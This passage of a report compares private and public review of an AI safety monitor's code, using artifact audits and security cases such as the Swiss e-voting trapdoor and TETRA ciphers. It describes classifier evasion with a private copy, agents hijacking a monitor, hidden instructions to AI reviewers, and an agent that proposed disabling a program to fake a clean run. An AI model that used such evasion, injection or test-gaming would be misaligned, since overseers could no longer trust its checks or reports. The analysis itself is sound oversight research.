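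In some fields, a bigger problem is that the data are no longer available. For 44 papers in the comparative judgement study, researchers replied that they couldn't supply their data, and most gave this reason.

A team that has built an AI monitor is more like the security researchers in several ways. Its code already exists in a usable form, its work may involve no patients, and the people asking for access are likely to work in the same small field. But it may also have commercial secrets. Of the 49 authors who offered Archer and colleagues conditional access, 15 cited proprietary data or intellectual property. The security results are still the closer comparison, but they are too limited to estimate how often such a team would grant access.

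### What a standing private repository would fix

If the monitor's team put its code, prompts and test data in a private repository before publishing and named a gatekeeper to handle requests, it would prevent most failures that come from preparing materials only when someone asks. In Gabelica's thesis, twelve authors could no longer access their data because they had left the institution or the project. One had misplaced the data, and another had an eight-gigabyte file that was too large to send. In the comparative judgement study, if all 44 authors who couldn't supply data had deposited it and a gatekeeper had released it, the success rate would have been 75% instead of 32%.

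The gatekeeper's address should belong to an office rather than one person, which would probably have prevented the dead address in the 2025 security review.

Naming a gatekeeper does much less to prevent requests from going unanswered. Archer and colleagues found that 79% of the data-sharing statements they analyzed in cardiology already put a person or group in charge of access. These arrangements often don't require an answer. According to an abstract from the Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing, most medical studies that planned to share data left approval to the lead researcher and set no timeframe. A gatekeeper who has to decide within 30 days, and whose refusals someone else can review, would improve on this.

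Data may remain unavailable even after researchers make a detailed promise to share it from a private repository. In *Promised Data Unavailable?* (2026), the psychologist Michèle Nuijten describes a trial published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2023 with a surprising result about mindfulness therapy. Its authors had promised to put the data in a password-protected university repository and release it for any purpose after a year. Nuijten's group emailed them repeatedly for nine months to request the data so it could verify the result, but got no answer. The journal replied that it encouraged sharing but did not require it, and could not make the authors approve the request.

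Nobody outside the trial team can tell whether that repository was ever created. A journal or conference could settle this by checking for the files before it publishes the paper. It would also need a penalty for authors who later ignore requests. Nuijten suggests several, including a correction stating that the data are unavailable and a temporary retraction.

A repository can't remove some of the reasons for refusal. Fourteen of the authors in Gabelica's thesis cited patient consent or an ethics committee's ban on outside sharing, and six said the data weren't theirs to share. A new project's team can settle permissions before depositing anything, but it can't easily get consent from people who took part years ago. Another eleven authors declined without a specific explanation. A critic could get the same kind of refusal if the gatekeeper works for the monitor's team.

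Private repositories can also expire. In *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026), researchers checked the artifacts of 104 papers on using AI to confirm software vulnerabilities. Two were on a service that hides authors' names during peer review. Both links worked at the first check but had expired when the researchers returned to download the files. A third anonymous repository contained a copy of another project's benchmark. A gatekeeper could have promptly granted every request for that repository without noticing the problem, so someone needs to compare a repository's contents with the paper before relying on it.

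## Studies that rerun published security code

Public release lets readers get code without asking for it, but it doesn't mean that anyone has run it. In each of four audits of computer security papers, researchers found that a large share of the code was missing, incomplete or unusable. The audits didn't cover AI safety tools, but many of the audited papers report how well a machine-learning system performs, as the monitor's paper does.

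### How much public code runs

Olszewski and colleagues (2023) examined 744 machine-learning papers published between 2013 and 2022 at the four leading security conferences. About 60% had no code. The team tried to run the 298 artifacts it found, following the authors' instructions, spending up to an hour fixing problems, and stopping model training after 10 hours. A result counted as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published number.

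Of the artifacts, 56% did not run. Only 59 ran and gave the reported results, which is 20% of the artifacts and 8% of the papers. Most of the others that ran produced nothing the team could compare with the paper. One paper claimed a performance improvement, for example, but its program printed only "DONE!". Another repository had more than 70 files and no instructions, and its authors had disabled the code in the main file. Of the 269 papers without available data, 243 did not explain why it was unavailable.

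These figures are partly history, since only one of the four conferences had an artifact committee in those years. For their 2025 study of four smaller security conferences, Olszewski and colleagues kept similar time limits but accepted results within 10% of the published ones. About 35% of the 579 artifacts ran and 51% did not. Most of the rest needed hardware or licenses that the team lacked. (The study's totals vary, and its chart of the reruns covers only 489 artifacts, but 36% of those ran.)

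Only 78 of the study's 2,009 papers, or 3.9%, had a reproducible artifact. Most of the others fell short because they had no artifact, not because someone ran the code and got a different answer. "Reproducible" also seems to mean that the artifact was built to regenerate the paper's results and that it ran. The study doesn't state that all 78 matched the published numbers. The share of papers with code rose from about 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023, and the share with code that ran rose from less than 1% to 21%.

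*Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* (Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson, 2026) covers 97 artifacts from the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium and the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference (ACSAC), in 2020 and a more recent year. All had earned a Reproduced badge, which means a committee had already used them to obtain the main results, so the code should have been in good shape. According to *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026), an article from the researchers' institute, the researchers did not contact the original authors but could search the web and ask AI models for help, and they generally stopped after an hour.

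The researchers got 43 of the 97 artifacts to run, or 44%. Of the rest, 12 were missing or incomplete, 23 needed unusual hardware or software, and 19 did not run in time. Among the 62 artifacts that the researchers had a fair chance of running, the success rate was 69%. Only 23 of the 97 took less than ten minutes of active work. Three artifacts that had worked during evaluation became unusable within four months.

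The audit closest to AI safety is *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Bo Chen's August 2026 study of 104 papers that use AI models to confirm software vulnerabilities. Chen could access the artifacts of 59 papers and ran a sample of 18. Ten completed their workflow unchanged, and an eleventh finished after Chen installed missing software. Because the sample is small, the true share of artifacts that complete their workflow unchanged could be anywhere from about 34% to 75%.

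| Audit | Starting point | Artifacts found | What ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olszewski and colleagues, 2023 | 744 papers | 298 | 44%, including 20% that gave the reported results |
| Olszewski and colleagues, 2025 | 2,009 papers | 579 | 35% |
| Mirkovic and colleagues, 2026 | 97 artifacts with Reproduced badges | 85 complete | 43 of 97, or 44% |
| *From Runnable to Verifiable*, 2026 | 104 papers | 59 | 10 of 18 sampled |

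A failed rerun in these audits is weak evidence against a paper's claim. Reruns usually failed because of missing files, poor instructions or changed software libraries, and a result can be true even if nobody can install the program that produced it. An hour is also a short time to spend on someone else's code. But a reader who gives up after an hour has learned no more about the claim than if the repository had been private.

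### Whether the output supports the claim

Olszewski and colleagues compared outputs with published numbers but did not check whether the code was correct. Mirkovic and colleagues did not assess the papers' claims either. Chen went further, using a public benchmark of 102 cases, each with a script that attacks a program with a known vulnerability and reports whether the attack worked.

Before running anything, Chen found that 58 of the 102 scripts contained a different vulnerability identifier from the one on their folder. At least two of the scripts attacked the wrong vulnerability, so the mismatch was not always a harmless labeling error.

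Of the 87 runs in the main round, 34 produced a sign of success, such as a crash. Chen then repeated many of the attacks on versions of the software in which the developers had fixed the vulnerability. A real demonstration should fail on those versions, but the sign of success still appeared in 20 of the 30 cases that Chen could judge.

One of these cases involves OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The script was supposed to crash it with a malformed message. Instead, it called one of the library's functions with an empty value, which can crash any version. A comment in the script describes this as simulating the vulnerability. A reviewer who ran only the vulnerable version would have seen the expected crash and might have approved the artifact.

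Chen also gave 19 of the scripts harmless input, and seven still reported success. One script reported failure even though its attack on Log4j, a common logging library, had worked.

Only two cases passed every check, but many never received all the checks, so two is a minimum. The count of 20 failures on fixed software may be too high. In some of those cases, the software archives no longer carried the fix, so the supposedly fixed version may have been just as vulnerable. A successful attack on that version would not be evidence against the script. Chen calls the results exploratory, and nearly all of the detailed evidence comes from one benchmark.

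The method is still useful for checking the monitor. For each harmful action in the test set, a reviewer could write a harmless one that looks similar, such as deleting a temporary file instead of a customer's records. If the monitor flags both, it may be reacting to the word "delete". This test requires permission to run the monitor but not public code, so a confidential committee could do it just as well.

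Releasing code, whether to reviewers only or to the public, doesn't establish where the published number came from. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that a Functional badge shows that code can produce results, not that it produced the ones in the paper. A reviewer needs records from the original run to confirm that.

### What committee review improved

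Two papers from 2026 cite the 2023 study by Olszewski and colleagues for nearly opposite conclusions about artifact committees. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* cites the study as finding that committees brought no statistically significant improvement in whether code was available or worked. Rani and Rossow (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, cite it as showing that committees improve success rates.

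Olszewski and colleagues ran a statistical test only on whether code was available. They compared the share of papers with code before and after 2020, when USENIX Security introduced its artifact committee, and found no significant difference (p = 0.068). The test was weak because it had only three years of data after the change and included three other conferences that had no committee at the time. The team also noticed that artifacts submitted to the USENIX committee ran more often than others, but there were too few to test statistically.

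Their 2025 study has better evidence, because two of its four conferences had set up committees in 2017. At ACSAC, artifacts that went through the committee were somewhere between 7 and 54 percentage points more likely to run than those that didn't. At WiSec, a conference on wireless and mobile security, the interval ran from 18 points less likely to 27 points more likely.

Olszewski and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the committees work. ACSAC's reviewers spend about a month exchanging problems and fixes with the authors, while WiSec's reviewers test what they receive and report the outcome. This explanation is plausible, and would favor a private review where reviewers can ask the team for help. But the two intervals overlap considerably, so the committees' effects may not differ much. Authors who know that their code works are also more likely to submit it, which would produce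 a gap even if the committee did not improve any code. Over the whole period, 40% of ACSAC's artifacts ran, compared with 36% at the European Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had no committee.

The type of badge made a large difference. At the two conferences with committees, the team could run these shares of the artifacts from 2017 to 2023:

| What the committee had done | Share that later ran |
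|---|---|
| Nothing, because the authors did not submit the artifact | 15% |
| Awarded an Available badge | 21% |
| Awarded a Functional badge | 53% |
| Awarded a Reproduced badge | 64% |

The Available badge was hardly a better sign than no review. The other two badges were much better, though only 22 artifacts had the highest one.

Committees also missed problems, or saw different material from what later readers could get. One paper had all three badges, but its public files contained only supplementary figures. Another had an Available badge and a link to an empty repository. Unreleased data was a main reason the team couldn't run some artifacts with Reproduced badges. In those cases the committee may well have done a proper check that nobody else could repeat.

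In a small direct test of the badges, the 2023 study's team followed the instructions for 19 badged papers from USENIX Security 2022 and agreed with the committee on 15. The disagreements came mostly from outdated software and from files that only the committee had permission to open, so they are not evidence that the committee was careless.

### Sharing is now common, checking less so

USENIX greatly increased the number of shared artifacts in 2025. That year, USENIX expected all authors of accepted papers to share their artifacts and submit them for the availability check. The conference's *Submission instructions* made that check mandatory but left the Functional and Reproduced checks optional. The counts come from *USENIX Security*, a page of statistics on the conference:

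| Year | Available | Functional | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 142 | 126 | 99 |
| 2025 | 394 | 204 | 150 |

In 2025, 190 of the 394 available artifacts had no badge showing that the committee had run them. Some may have failed the check, but many authors probably never asked for it. Public code at a leading security conference has therefore often not been checked, even when it has a badge for availability.

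The share of artifacts with a Reproduced badge fell from 70% to 38%, but the new rule brought in authors who would previously have stayed away from the committee, so the drop doesn't mean that the code got worse. The number of reproduced artifacts rose by about half.

It is less clear that such rules make authors share code they would otherwise have kept private. *Systems vs. Security*, ReproDB's comparison of conference records, describes open-science mandates as the strongest influence on participation in artifact evaluation. But in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) searched nearly 9,000 security papers for artifact links and found that recent policy changes did not consistently coincide with more sharing. Both findings can be true, because authors who would have posted their code anyway may now also submit it for evaluation.

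Vansteenhuyse and colleagues found a clear move toward stable hosting services when policies changed. This matters to anyone who wants to check a paper later, because *Research artifacts and citations in computer systems papers* found that about 20% of shared artifacts were inaccessible four years after publication, mostly those on personal and university websites.

### Using AI to rerun code

Much of the work in these audits was tedious. The 2023 study took more than eight person-years and the 2025 study more than four. If AI agents could install and run the code, a committee or an outside critic could check many more papers.

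*Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on papers from the 2023 study. One AI model estimated from the paper and instructions whether the code was likely to run, and an agent then tried to run it. The combined system agreed with the human team on 72% of 126 papers. A system that always predicted failure would have done slightly better, because about 74% of those artifacts had not run for the human team.

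Working alone, the agent set up 23 (28%) of the 82 artifacts that the human team had been able to run. It used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now far out of date, so the result is a poor guide to what current agents can do. During development, the agent also proposed disabling an entire program so that it would finish without an error. A reviewer who counted error-free runs would have recorded this as a success, so someone needs to inspect every change an agent makes.

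*Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026) describes a more recent system that collects evidence in a fixed order and then recommends a badge. Its recommendations matched human decisions about 71% of the time on 60 software engineering artifacts. This isn't accurate enough to award badges without human reviewers, but the system also writes a report on the evidence. In a study with eight experienced researchers, the reports seemed to help reviewers find evidence and feel more confident.

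*Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) takes a narrower approach that may suit safety claims better. Its agent writes scripts to regenerate a paper's tables, and it has helped reveal inconsistencies between papers and their artifacts. For the monitor, such an agent could recalculate the 94% from the logs and flag any difference between the alarm thresholds used in the paper and the code.

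A reviewer who runs an AI agent through a commercial service has to send the private repository to another company, which the confidentiality agreement may forbid. Heye and colleagues recommend developing models that reviewers can run on their own machines, though they found local models much slower. The team under review could also hide instructions to the AI in its files. Heye and colleagues expect such manipulation to be rare and think that isolated machines and expert review would limit the harm. Reviewers should be more wary of manipulation when a valuable product is at stake.

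### Security flaws in released code

Running a stranger's code can be dangerous, even if the stranger means well. In their 2025 study, Olszewski and colleagues found an artifact that switched off address space layout randomization, a defense that makes many attacks on a computer's memory harder, and never switched it back on. The instructions didn't mention this. The team emailed the artifact's authors twice and got no reply.

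Artifact committees don't normally look for such problems. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that whether an artifact works is a separate question from whether it is safe for a stranger to run.

Rani and Rossow scanned 1,388 artifacts published between 2023 and 2025 at the four leading security conferences, and their tools raised 132,431 warnings. Such tools raise many false alarms, so the researchers examined five examples of each of the 50 most widespread types of warning. Of these 250 warnings, 138 were false alarms, 102 concerned poor practices with no clear route for an attacker, and 10 (4%) were plausible risks. The sample leaves out rarer types of warning, so 4% is not an estimate for all 132,431.

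One of the 10 was in a verification tool that saves its work in a cache file. The next time the tool runs, it loads the file before checking whether the contents are genuine, and the file format allows code hidden inside to run when the file is loaded. An attacker could therefore publish an ordinary-looking test problem with a malicious cache file, and anyone who ran the tool on it would run the attacker's code.

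This kind of flaw matters more for a safety monitor than for most research code. Many of the poor practices were harmless only because the program never received input from an outsider. But a monitor has to read the actions of an AI agent that may be misbehaving or following an attacker's instructions. If the monitor passes part of an action to the command line, the agent might be able to take over the monitor.

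Rani and Rossow also used AI models to separate security-relevant warnings from false alarms. The most accurate, Claude Sonnet 5 working as an agent, classified 94.4% of the warnings correctly but identified only four of the 10 plausible risks. GPT-5.6 identified nine, but also wrongly flagged six false alarms as risks. GPT-5.6's result is better for a reviewer who wants to miss as little as possible, since dismissing six false alarms takes little time.

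The more accurate model cost about $0.23 per warning, or roughly $22 per artifact at the average of 95 warnings. Either a public critic or a confidential committee could afford that. Whoever runs the code should use an isolated machine with no passwords or private files on it.

### Which benefits need public release

A confidential committee can do most of the checks described here. It can run the code, compare the output with the paper, try harmless inputs and scan for security flaws. It can also ask the developers for help and may see data that they can't publish, which gives it an advantage over the researchers who conducted the audits. For the monitor, that help and data would matter more than having the code on a public website.

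To reuse the monitor, whether to improve it or to compare it with its own, another laboratory needs a copy of the code and permission to use it. A gated release could provide both to approved applicants, but a reviewer-only release can't, because the reviewers may use the code only to assess the claim. Even public release doesn't guarantee reuse. *Position Paper*, a 2026 essay by Mirkovic and Balenson, argues that artifact evaluation has improved the availability and quality of artifacts but has not yet increased their reuse.

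A second committee could check the monitor again in later years without a public release if an outside host kept a frozen copy, including the exact software libraries and AI model, and gave the committee access. But someone would have to pay for the storage, keep the permissions valid and decide that a new review was worthwhile, whereas a doubtful reader can download public code. Both public and private code need maintenance, but fewer people would notice if code in a private repository stopped working.

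Criticism from unexpected people is the hardest benefit of public code release for a review committee to replace, because the committee includes only people someone thought to invite. Chen didn't need approval to find that 58 scripts contained the wrong identifier, and Rani and Rossow didn't need the developers' permission to examine 1,388 artifacts.

Such critics may never turn up, though. The GitHub repositories that Rani and Rossow studied had an average of 127 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, and 94% had at least one star. But 29% had no forks, which are the copies that people usually make on GitHub before changing someone else's code. Stars and forks don't show whether anyone checked the results.

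In the first months after publication, having a committee rerun the monitor and try new cases would probably test the 94% figure better than posting the code in a public repository that no one reviews. The longer other people rely on the monitor, the more it matters that someone outside the original review can still examine it.

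## Security products reviewed in private and in public

Private review has a longer record in computer security than in AI safety. Four cases are especially useful because people relied on the products for years before researchers published serious findings about them: a Swiss online voting system, Huawei's telecoms equipment, California's voting machines, and the encryption in emergency-service radios. None of these is an AI safety tool. The reviewers differed in how much time they had and in their skill, independence and freedom to publish, so secrecy doesn't explain everything that went wrong.

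### Swiss Post's voting system

Swiss Post launched an online voting system in 2016 with software from the Spanish company Scytl. In 2018 it proposed a new version, sVote 2.1, which was supposed to let auditors prove that nobody had altered the votes.

The old version had passed certification, and the new one was partway through. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Redesign and relaunch of trials* (2020) lists six kinds of examination that the rules required, including checks of the cryptographic protocol, the software's functions and its resistance to intruders. The cantons were formally responsible for all six, but for five of them the examiners' client was the company that provided the system.

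Federal law required the provider to publish the new version's source code, and Swiss Post opened it on February 7, 2019, as a gated release. Swiss Post's *Electronic Voting Solution Source Code Access Agreement* let almost anyone who accepted the terms register as an individual, but not on behalf of an employer or institution. Swiss Post logged each person's access and prohibited sharing the code. Researchers had to report flaws confidentially and wait at least 45 days after the last message about a flaw before publishing it, or longer if the owners required it.

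Each new message restarted the waiting period, so the wait could easily exceed 45 days. A researcher who reported a flaw on the first day could not have published it without the owners' consent before March 24, which was also the last day of a public test in which anyone could try to break into the running system. Another clause banned actions intended to harm the owners' reputation, which might have worried anyone planning to publish a damaging result.

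Lewis, Pereira and Teague, who wrote *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (2019), avoided these terms by downloading an unofficial copy of the code, which researchers with official access confirmed was genuine. According to Lewis (2019), the three decided not to sign a non-disclosure agreement and contacted Swiss Post only as a courtesy. They published on March 12, which was 33 days after the code became available.

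They found the flaw in the mixing of votes. Before the count, several servers in turn shuffle the encrypted votes so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. Each server has to prove that it puts out the same votes it took in. As part of the proof, it commits to some secret numbers, much as a developer can commit to a file with a hash. The proof is worthless unless the commitment is binding, meaning that the server can't later claim to have chosen different numbers.

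To commit to a single number a, the server picks a random number r and computes

c = Hʳ × Gᵃ

where H and G are public values. This is binding only if nobody knows the exponent e for which G = Hᵉ. A server that knows e can pretend that it committed to another number b, by replacing r with r + e(a − b). For example, suppose that e is 5 and the server committed to a = 3 with r = 10. Then c is H²⁵, because 10 + 5 × 3 = 25. The server can later claim that it chose b = 1 and r = 20, because 20 + 5 × 1 is also 25.

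The Swiss software created H and G by raising a known number to random exponents, so it briefly had what it needed to calculate e. The proof depended on the server then deleting those exponents. A server that kept them could change votes and produce a proof that passed every check. Lewis and colleagues attached working examples of such false proofs. The usual remedy is to derive H and G from a hash function in a way that anyone can repeat, so that no server chooses the exponents.

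Thomas Haines in Norway and Rolf Haenni in Switzerland found the same flaw independently. This suggests that a specialist with the code and a few weeks could find it, and that the earlier examinations were poor. But the private process may have caught it earlier. Swiss Post stated that the error had been identified in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Scytl (2019) called this a misinterpretation. If Swiss Post was right, people inside the project had known about the flaw for two years, and publication mattered mainly because it forced a repair.

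More flaws followed within weeks. On March 25 the same three researchers showed in *How not to prove your election outcome* (2019) that a server could also produce false proofs of decryption. Four days later, the Swiss Federal Chancellery announced in *Federal Chancellery to review e-voting* (2019) that another flaw affected the older system four cantons were already using. Swiss Post withdrew that system from the May vote. The Chancellery had no indication that anyone had used the flaws to manipulate votes.

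The people attacking the running system had found much less. The organizers accepted 16 of their reports, all about departures from best practice, and nobody broke into the system or changed a vote. A safety tool could likewise survive a public attack contest and still have a serious flaw visible in its code.

The Chancellery concluded that the old examinations had not been effective enough. Under the redesign, the federal government commissions most examinations itself. The new rules also give people free and anonymous access to the code and an explicit right to publish what they find. According to Swiss Post's *Community programme*, Swiss Post released all the relevant parts of its next system during 2021, and people can view them without registering.

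The government then hired Haines, Pereira and Teague to examine that system. *Running the Race* (Haines, Pereira and Teague, 2022) reports that the system's specification had improved considerably but that the system still had significant security problems. One was that the software checked whether a message had a valid signature but not whose signature it was. The examiners now had public code, a government client and plenty of time, so their findings can't be credited to openness alone. Public code also doesn't prevent operational failures. In March 2026 the canton of Basel City could not count 2,048 electronic votes because the keys to the electronic ballot box failed (Swissinfo, 2026).

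### Huawei's source code

Huawei's equipment in Britain went through a much longer private review. The company's UK subsidiary owns the evaluation centre in Banbury, which opened in November 2010 under an arrangement with the British government, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*. Gilmore (2020), in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, put the team at about 50 people with full access to the source code. They were Huawei UK employees under British oversight, as the blogger Harrowell pointed out. The public could not read the code, but the oversight board published a report each year.

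The board's 2019 report criticized "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security, according to Dark Reading's *UK Watchdog Criticizes Huawei for Lax Software Security, Development* (2019). A more basic problem it revealed was that, after more than eight years, the reviewers still could not routinely confirm that the products they tested were the same as those in British networks, as Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) explains.

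Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the device runs. A reviewer who has approved the source code therefore still has to check whether the binary on the device was built from it.

A reviewer can compile the approved source code and compare the result with the binary on the device, but the same source code often produces different binaries. The compiler may insert the date or a folder name, and a newer version may translate the same line differently. If two binaries differ in 4,000 places, a reviewer will struggle to tell a harmless date from a hidden back door.

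A reproducible build avoids this problem. The developers record the exact source code, compiler, libraries and settings, and remove dates and other incidental details, so anyone who repeats the build gets an identical file. The reviewer then only needs to compare two hashes. A match shows that the device is running software built from the approved source code, unless someone has tampered with the compiler in a way that affects both builds.

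Huawei fell far short of this standard. According to Skadden, its teams built software on virtual machines that were not clean, installed unnecessary or duplicate tools, and managed the source code poorly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wanted every Huawei product in the country to have a repeatable build. This would let reviewers compare the installed binary with one built from their own copy of the source code, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*.

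The reviewers could not match the source code to the equipment, and publishing the code would not have helped, because the public could not have matched it either. More time or staff would not have solved the problem. The reviewers' independence is harder to judge. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the center's independence from Huawei's headquarters and found no major concern, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*, though a critic might still object that Huawei employed the reviewers. But the oversight board was free to publish very unfavorable findings and did so.

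The reviewers could not make Huawei fix its software quickly. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported progress in matching binaries but no overall improvement in software quality during 2020, ten years after the center opened. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) emphasized that the NCSC did not attribute the defects to Chinese state interference. Gilmore considered many of the security problems typical of the industry. He may be right, but the center examined only Huawei, so its reports can't show whether competitors' equipment was any better.

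Parts of an AI monitor are easier to match to the reviewed version than telecoms software is. A reviewer can check which model is running by hashing the file that contains it, without retraining the model, which rarely gives exactly the same result. A reproducible build lets the reviewer check the program around the model. Hashing doesn't work if the monitor sends each action to another company's model over the internet, because the reviewer has no file to hash.

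### California's voting machines

In 2007 California had skilled outsiders review confidential code, and they found serious flaws in about two months. Debra Bowen, who oversaw the state's elections, commissioned the University of California to examine voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia that were already certified for use. David Wagner of Berkeley led the review of source code and documents, and Matt Bishop of Davis led the teams that attacked the machines, according to Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*.

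The review began on May 31, according to the EFF, a digital-rights group. In *California voting systems code review now released*, Blaze recalls that 42 researchers from around the country worked on it for two months. The team that read Hart's source code had only four members, who are named in *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System* (Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues, 2007).

The voting machines, documents and source code were kept in locked cages under video surveillance when nobody was using them, according to Campus Technology's *California Enlists Higher Ed Hackers To Test Voting Machines* (2007). But the source-code reports were publicly available online by August 2, nine weeks after the review began.

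The reviewers concluded that Diebold's software could not guarantee a trustworthy election. They found design flaws that led directly to weaknesses an attacker could use to change the outcome. They also found that many of the attacks on Hart's system would have been extremely hard to detect or correct. Rubin (2007), in *California source code study results*, quotes both findings and argues that they should end the use of these machines in public elections.

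The attack teams compromised all three voting systems, according to the California Secretary of State's *Overview of Red Team Reports*. Their tests did not account for precautions that the vendors, the state or the counties might have taken, so the results don't show how easily someone could have stolen a real election. The vendors heavily criticized the attack reports. Even so, a county that relied on such precautions could now see which attacks those precautions had to prevent.

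A fourth vendor, ES&S, was much less cooperative. California asked the vendors for their materials on March 26 and gave them 30 days. According to electionline (2007), ES&S took three months and delivered only after the state began trying to get the code from an escrow facility, an outside company that holds a copy for such situations. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that refusing to cooperate seemed to carry no penalty, and he expected other vendors to copy the tactic. He then updated *More on the California Voting Machine Review* to report that Bowen had withdrawn certification from the ES&S system because the company had not complied.

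She also decertified the Diebold and Sequoia systems and the Hart system under review, then allowed their use under new conditions. For example, if a Diebold or Sequoia machine crashed, officials had to take it out of service and check every vote on it by hand.

California's case is the best evidence that reviewers can find serious flaws in confidential code, even in a short time. The code could stay private because the state chose independent specialists, gave them full access and published their conclusions. The state could also stop counties from using the machines. A team that invites a few people to review its AI monitor can easily copy security measures such as the locked cages, but its reviewers will have none of the state's power unless a customer or regulator backs them.

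### The secret ciphers in TETRA radios

TETRA is a radio standard used by police, emergency services, armed forces and industry in more than 100 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) introduced it in 1995 with secret ciphers, which scramble messages using a key. Manufacturers could get the details only under strict confidentiality terms, so independent researchers could not study the ciphers properly for nearly three decades.

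In 2021, three researchers at the Dutch company Midnight Blue bought a Motorola radio and took it apart to recover the ciphers, according to Computer Weekly. In July 2023, after giving those affected time to respond, they announced five vulnerabilities. The most striking was in a cipher called TEA1, which reduces its 80-bit key to a much shorter one that an attacker can find on an ordinary computer in minutes, according to Midnight Blue's *TETRA:BURST*.

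The shorter key has 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possible values. A laptop that could try them all in one minute would need more than 500 million years to try every 80-bit key. A customer who read "80-bit key" in a brochure could not have known about the reduction.

ETSI deliberately weakened the cipher to comply with export rules, which limited the strength of encryption that companies could sell outside Europe. ETSI's Brian Murgatroyd discusses the decision in Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. When ETSI played down the findings, the researchers responded by breaking TEA1 on a laptop from 1998, according to Crypto Museum. The laptop was only about three years newer than the standard, so it is hard to argue that the short key had become weak only recently.

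The designers already knew about the short key, so better reviewers or more time would not have helped much here. Secrecy mattered because it kept the people who bought the radios from finding out. Anyone who learned about the key under a confidentiality agreement would have had trouble warning them.

ETSI changed its policy in 2023 and announced that it would publish the ciphers. Academic cryptographers have since begun to study them. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, one of the resulting papers, points out that two earlier secret ciphers in ETSI standards, A5/1 and GEA, also had weaknesses that might allow practical attacks.

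In 2025 Midnight Blue examined an extra layer of encryption that users had seen as protection against the 2023 attacks. The Stack reported that this layer, too, included a deliberately weakened version, which cut the effective strength of a 128-bit key to 56 bits.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have a rule against designs that depend on being kept secret. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a system should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. The modern version, Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is known.

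The reason is that an owner can replace a key in seconds if an enemy learns it, whereas replacing a compromised design may mean replacing every radio in the country. Designs are also much harder to keep secret. Every TETRA radio contained the ciphers, so patient work on a single radio was enough to recover them.

The principle doesn't require anyone to publish a design. A developer can build a system that would stay secure if published and still keep it private, as an extra obstacle for attackers. But secrecy then protects users less than the developer might suppose, and it may keep critics from finding a flaw. For example, Swiss Post said an attacker would have needed control of its servers and help from several insiders to exploit the Swiss trapdoor. People in that position could probably have seen the code anyway, so hiding it would mainly have kept it from researchers who wanted to fix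 the flaw.

It is much less clear that the principle holds for a classifier, an AI model that decides whether a request or action is harmful. A classifier normally has no key. The numbers that make up the model determine which harmful actions it catches, so an attacker with a copy can search for ones it misses on their own computer.

Suppose each reworded version of a harmful request has a 0.1% chance of getting past the classifier, independently of the others. An attacker who can reach the classifier only through a company's product, and who loses the account after ten failures, has about a 1% chance of success. With a private copy, the attacker can test 5,000 versions without anyone noticing, and has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works. Real versions would not be independent, and attackers can open new accounts, but practicing offline is still a large advantage. An attacker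 with a private copy can also use the model's internal numbers to work out which changes are most likely to succeed, which is faster than guessing.

Retraining the classifier whenever those numbers leak is a poor substitute for replacing a cryptographic key. A new key makes the old one useless, but a retrained classifier will probably still miss many of the same requests because it has learned from similar data. Google's text watermark, by contrast, fits the principle well, since the method is public and only a replaceable key is secret.

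Keeping a classifier private can provide real protection, especially if it runs only on the developer's own servers. It is uncertain how long that protection lasts, because attackers can learn a good deal by sending requests to the product. They can also practice on a similar public model, hoping that inputs that fool it will also fool the private classifier.

The principle is still useful for testing a developer's claims. The team with the AI monitor could report one catch rate against people who know nothing about the monitor and another against people who have its code, prompt and threshold. If the first is 94% and the second is 40%, much of the protection depends on secrecy, and customers should know that. Confidential reviewers are well placed to measure the second rate because they can attack the monitor with full knowledge of it without exposing the code to real attackers.

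### How much secrecy explains

Secrecy played a different part in each of the four cases:

| Case | Effect of secrecy | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss Post | Kept outside specialists away from the older system for about three years | Most examiners worked for the provider; the outsiders were experts in exactly this kind of proof |
| Huawei | Little, since the reviewers had the source code and the board published its conclusions | Builds that nobody could match to the equipment; slow repairs |
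| California | Little once the state had the code, though earlier certification had missed the problems | Independent specialists, public reports and the state's power over sales |
| TETRA | Hid a deliberate weakness from customers for 28 years | The people who knew were not free to tell, or had no reason to |

The most informative comparison is between Switzerland and California, where products that had passed official checks turned out to have serious flaws once independent specialists read the code. In Switzerland the specialists acted on their own initiative, whereas in California the state invited them. A private review might therefore work as well as a public release if someone other than the developer chooses the reviewers and they can publish their findings. But the two voting systems come from different countries and decades, and no experiment has varied the conditions of review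 one at a time.

### Famous failures are a selected sample

These cases became well known because something went wrong. When a private reviewer finds a flaw and the developer quietly fixes it, there is usually nothing to write about. If someone had fully corrected the Swiss error in 2017, few people would have heard of it.

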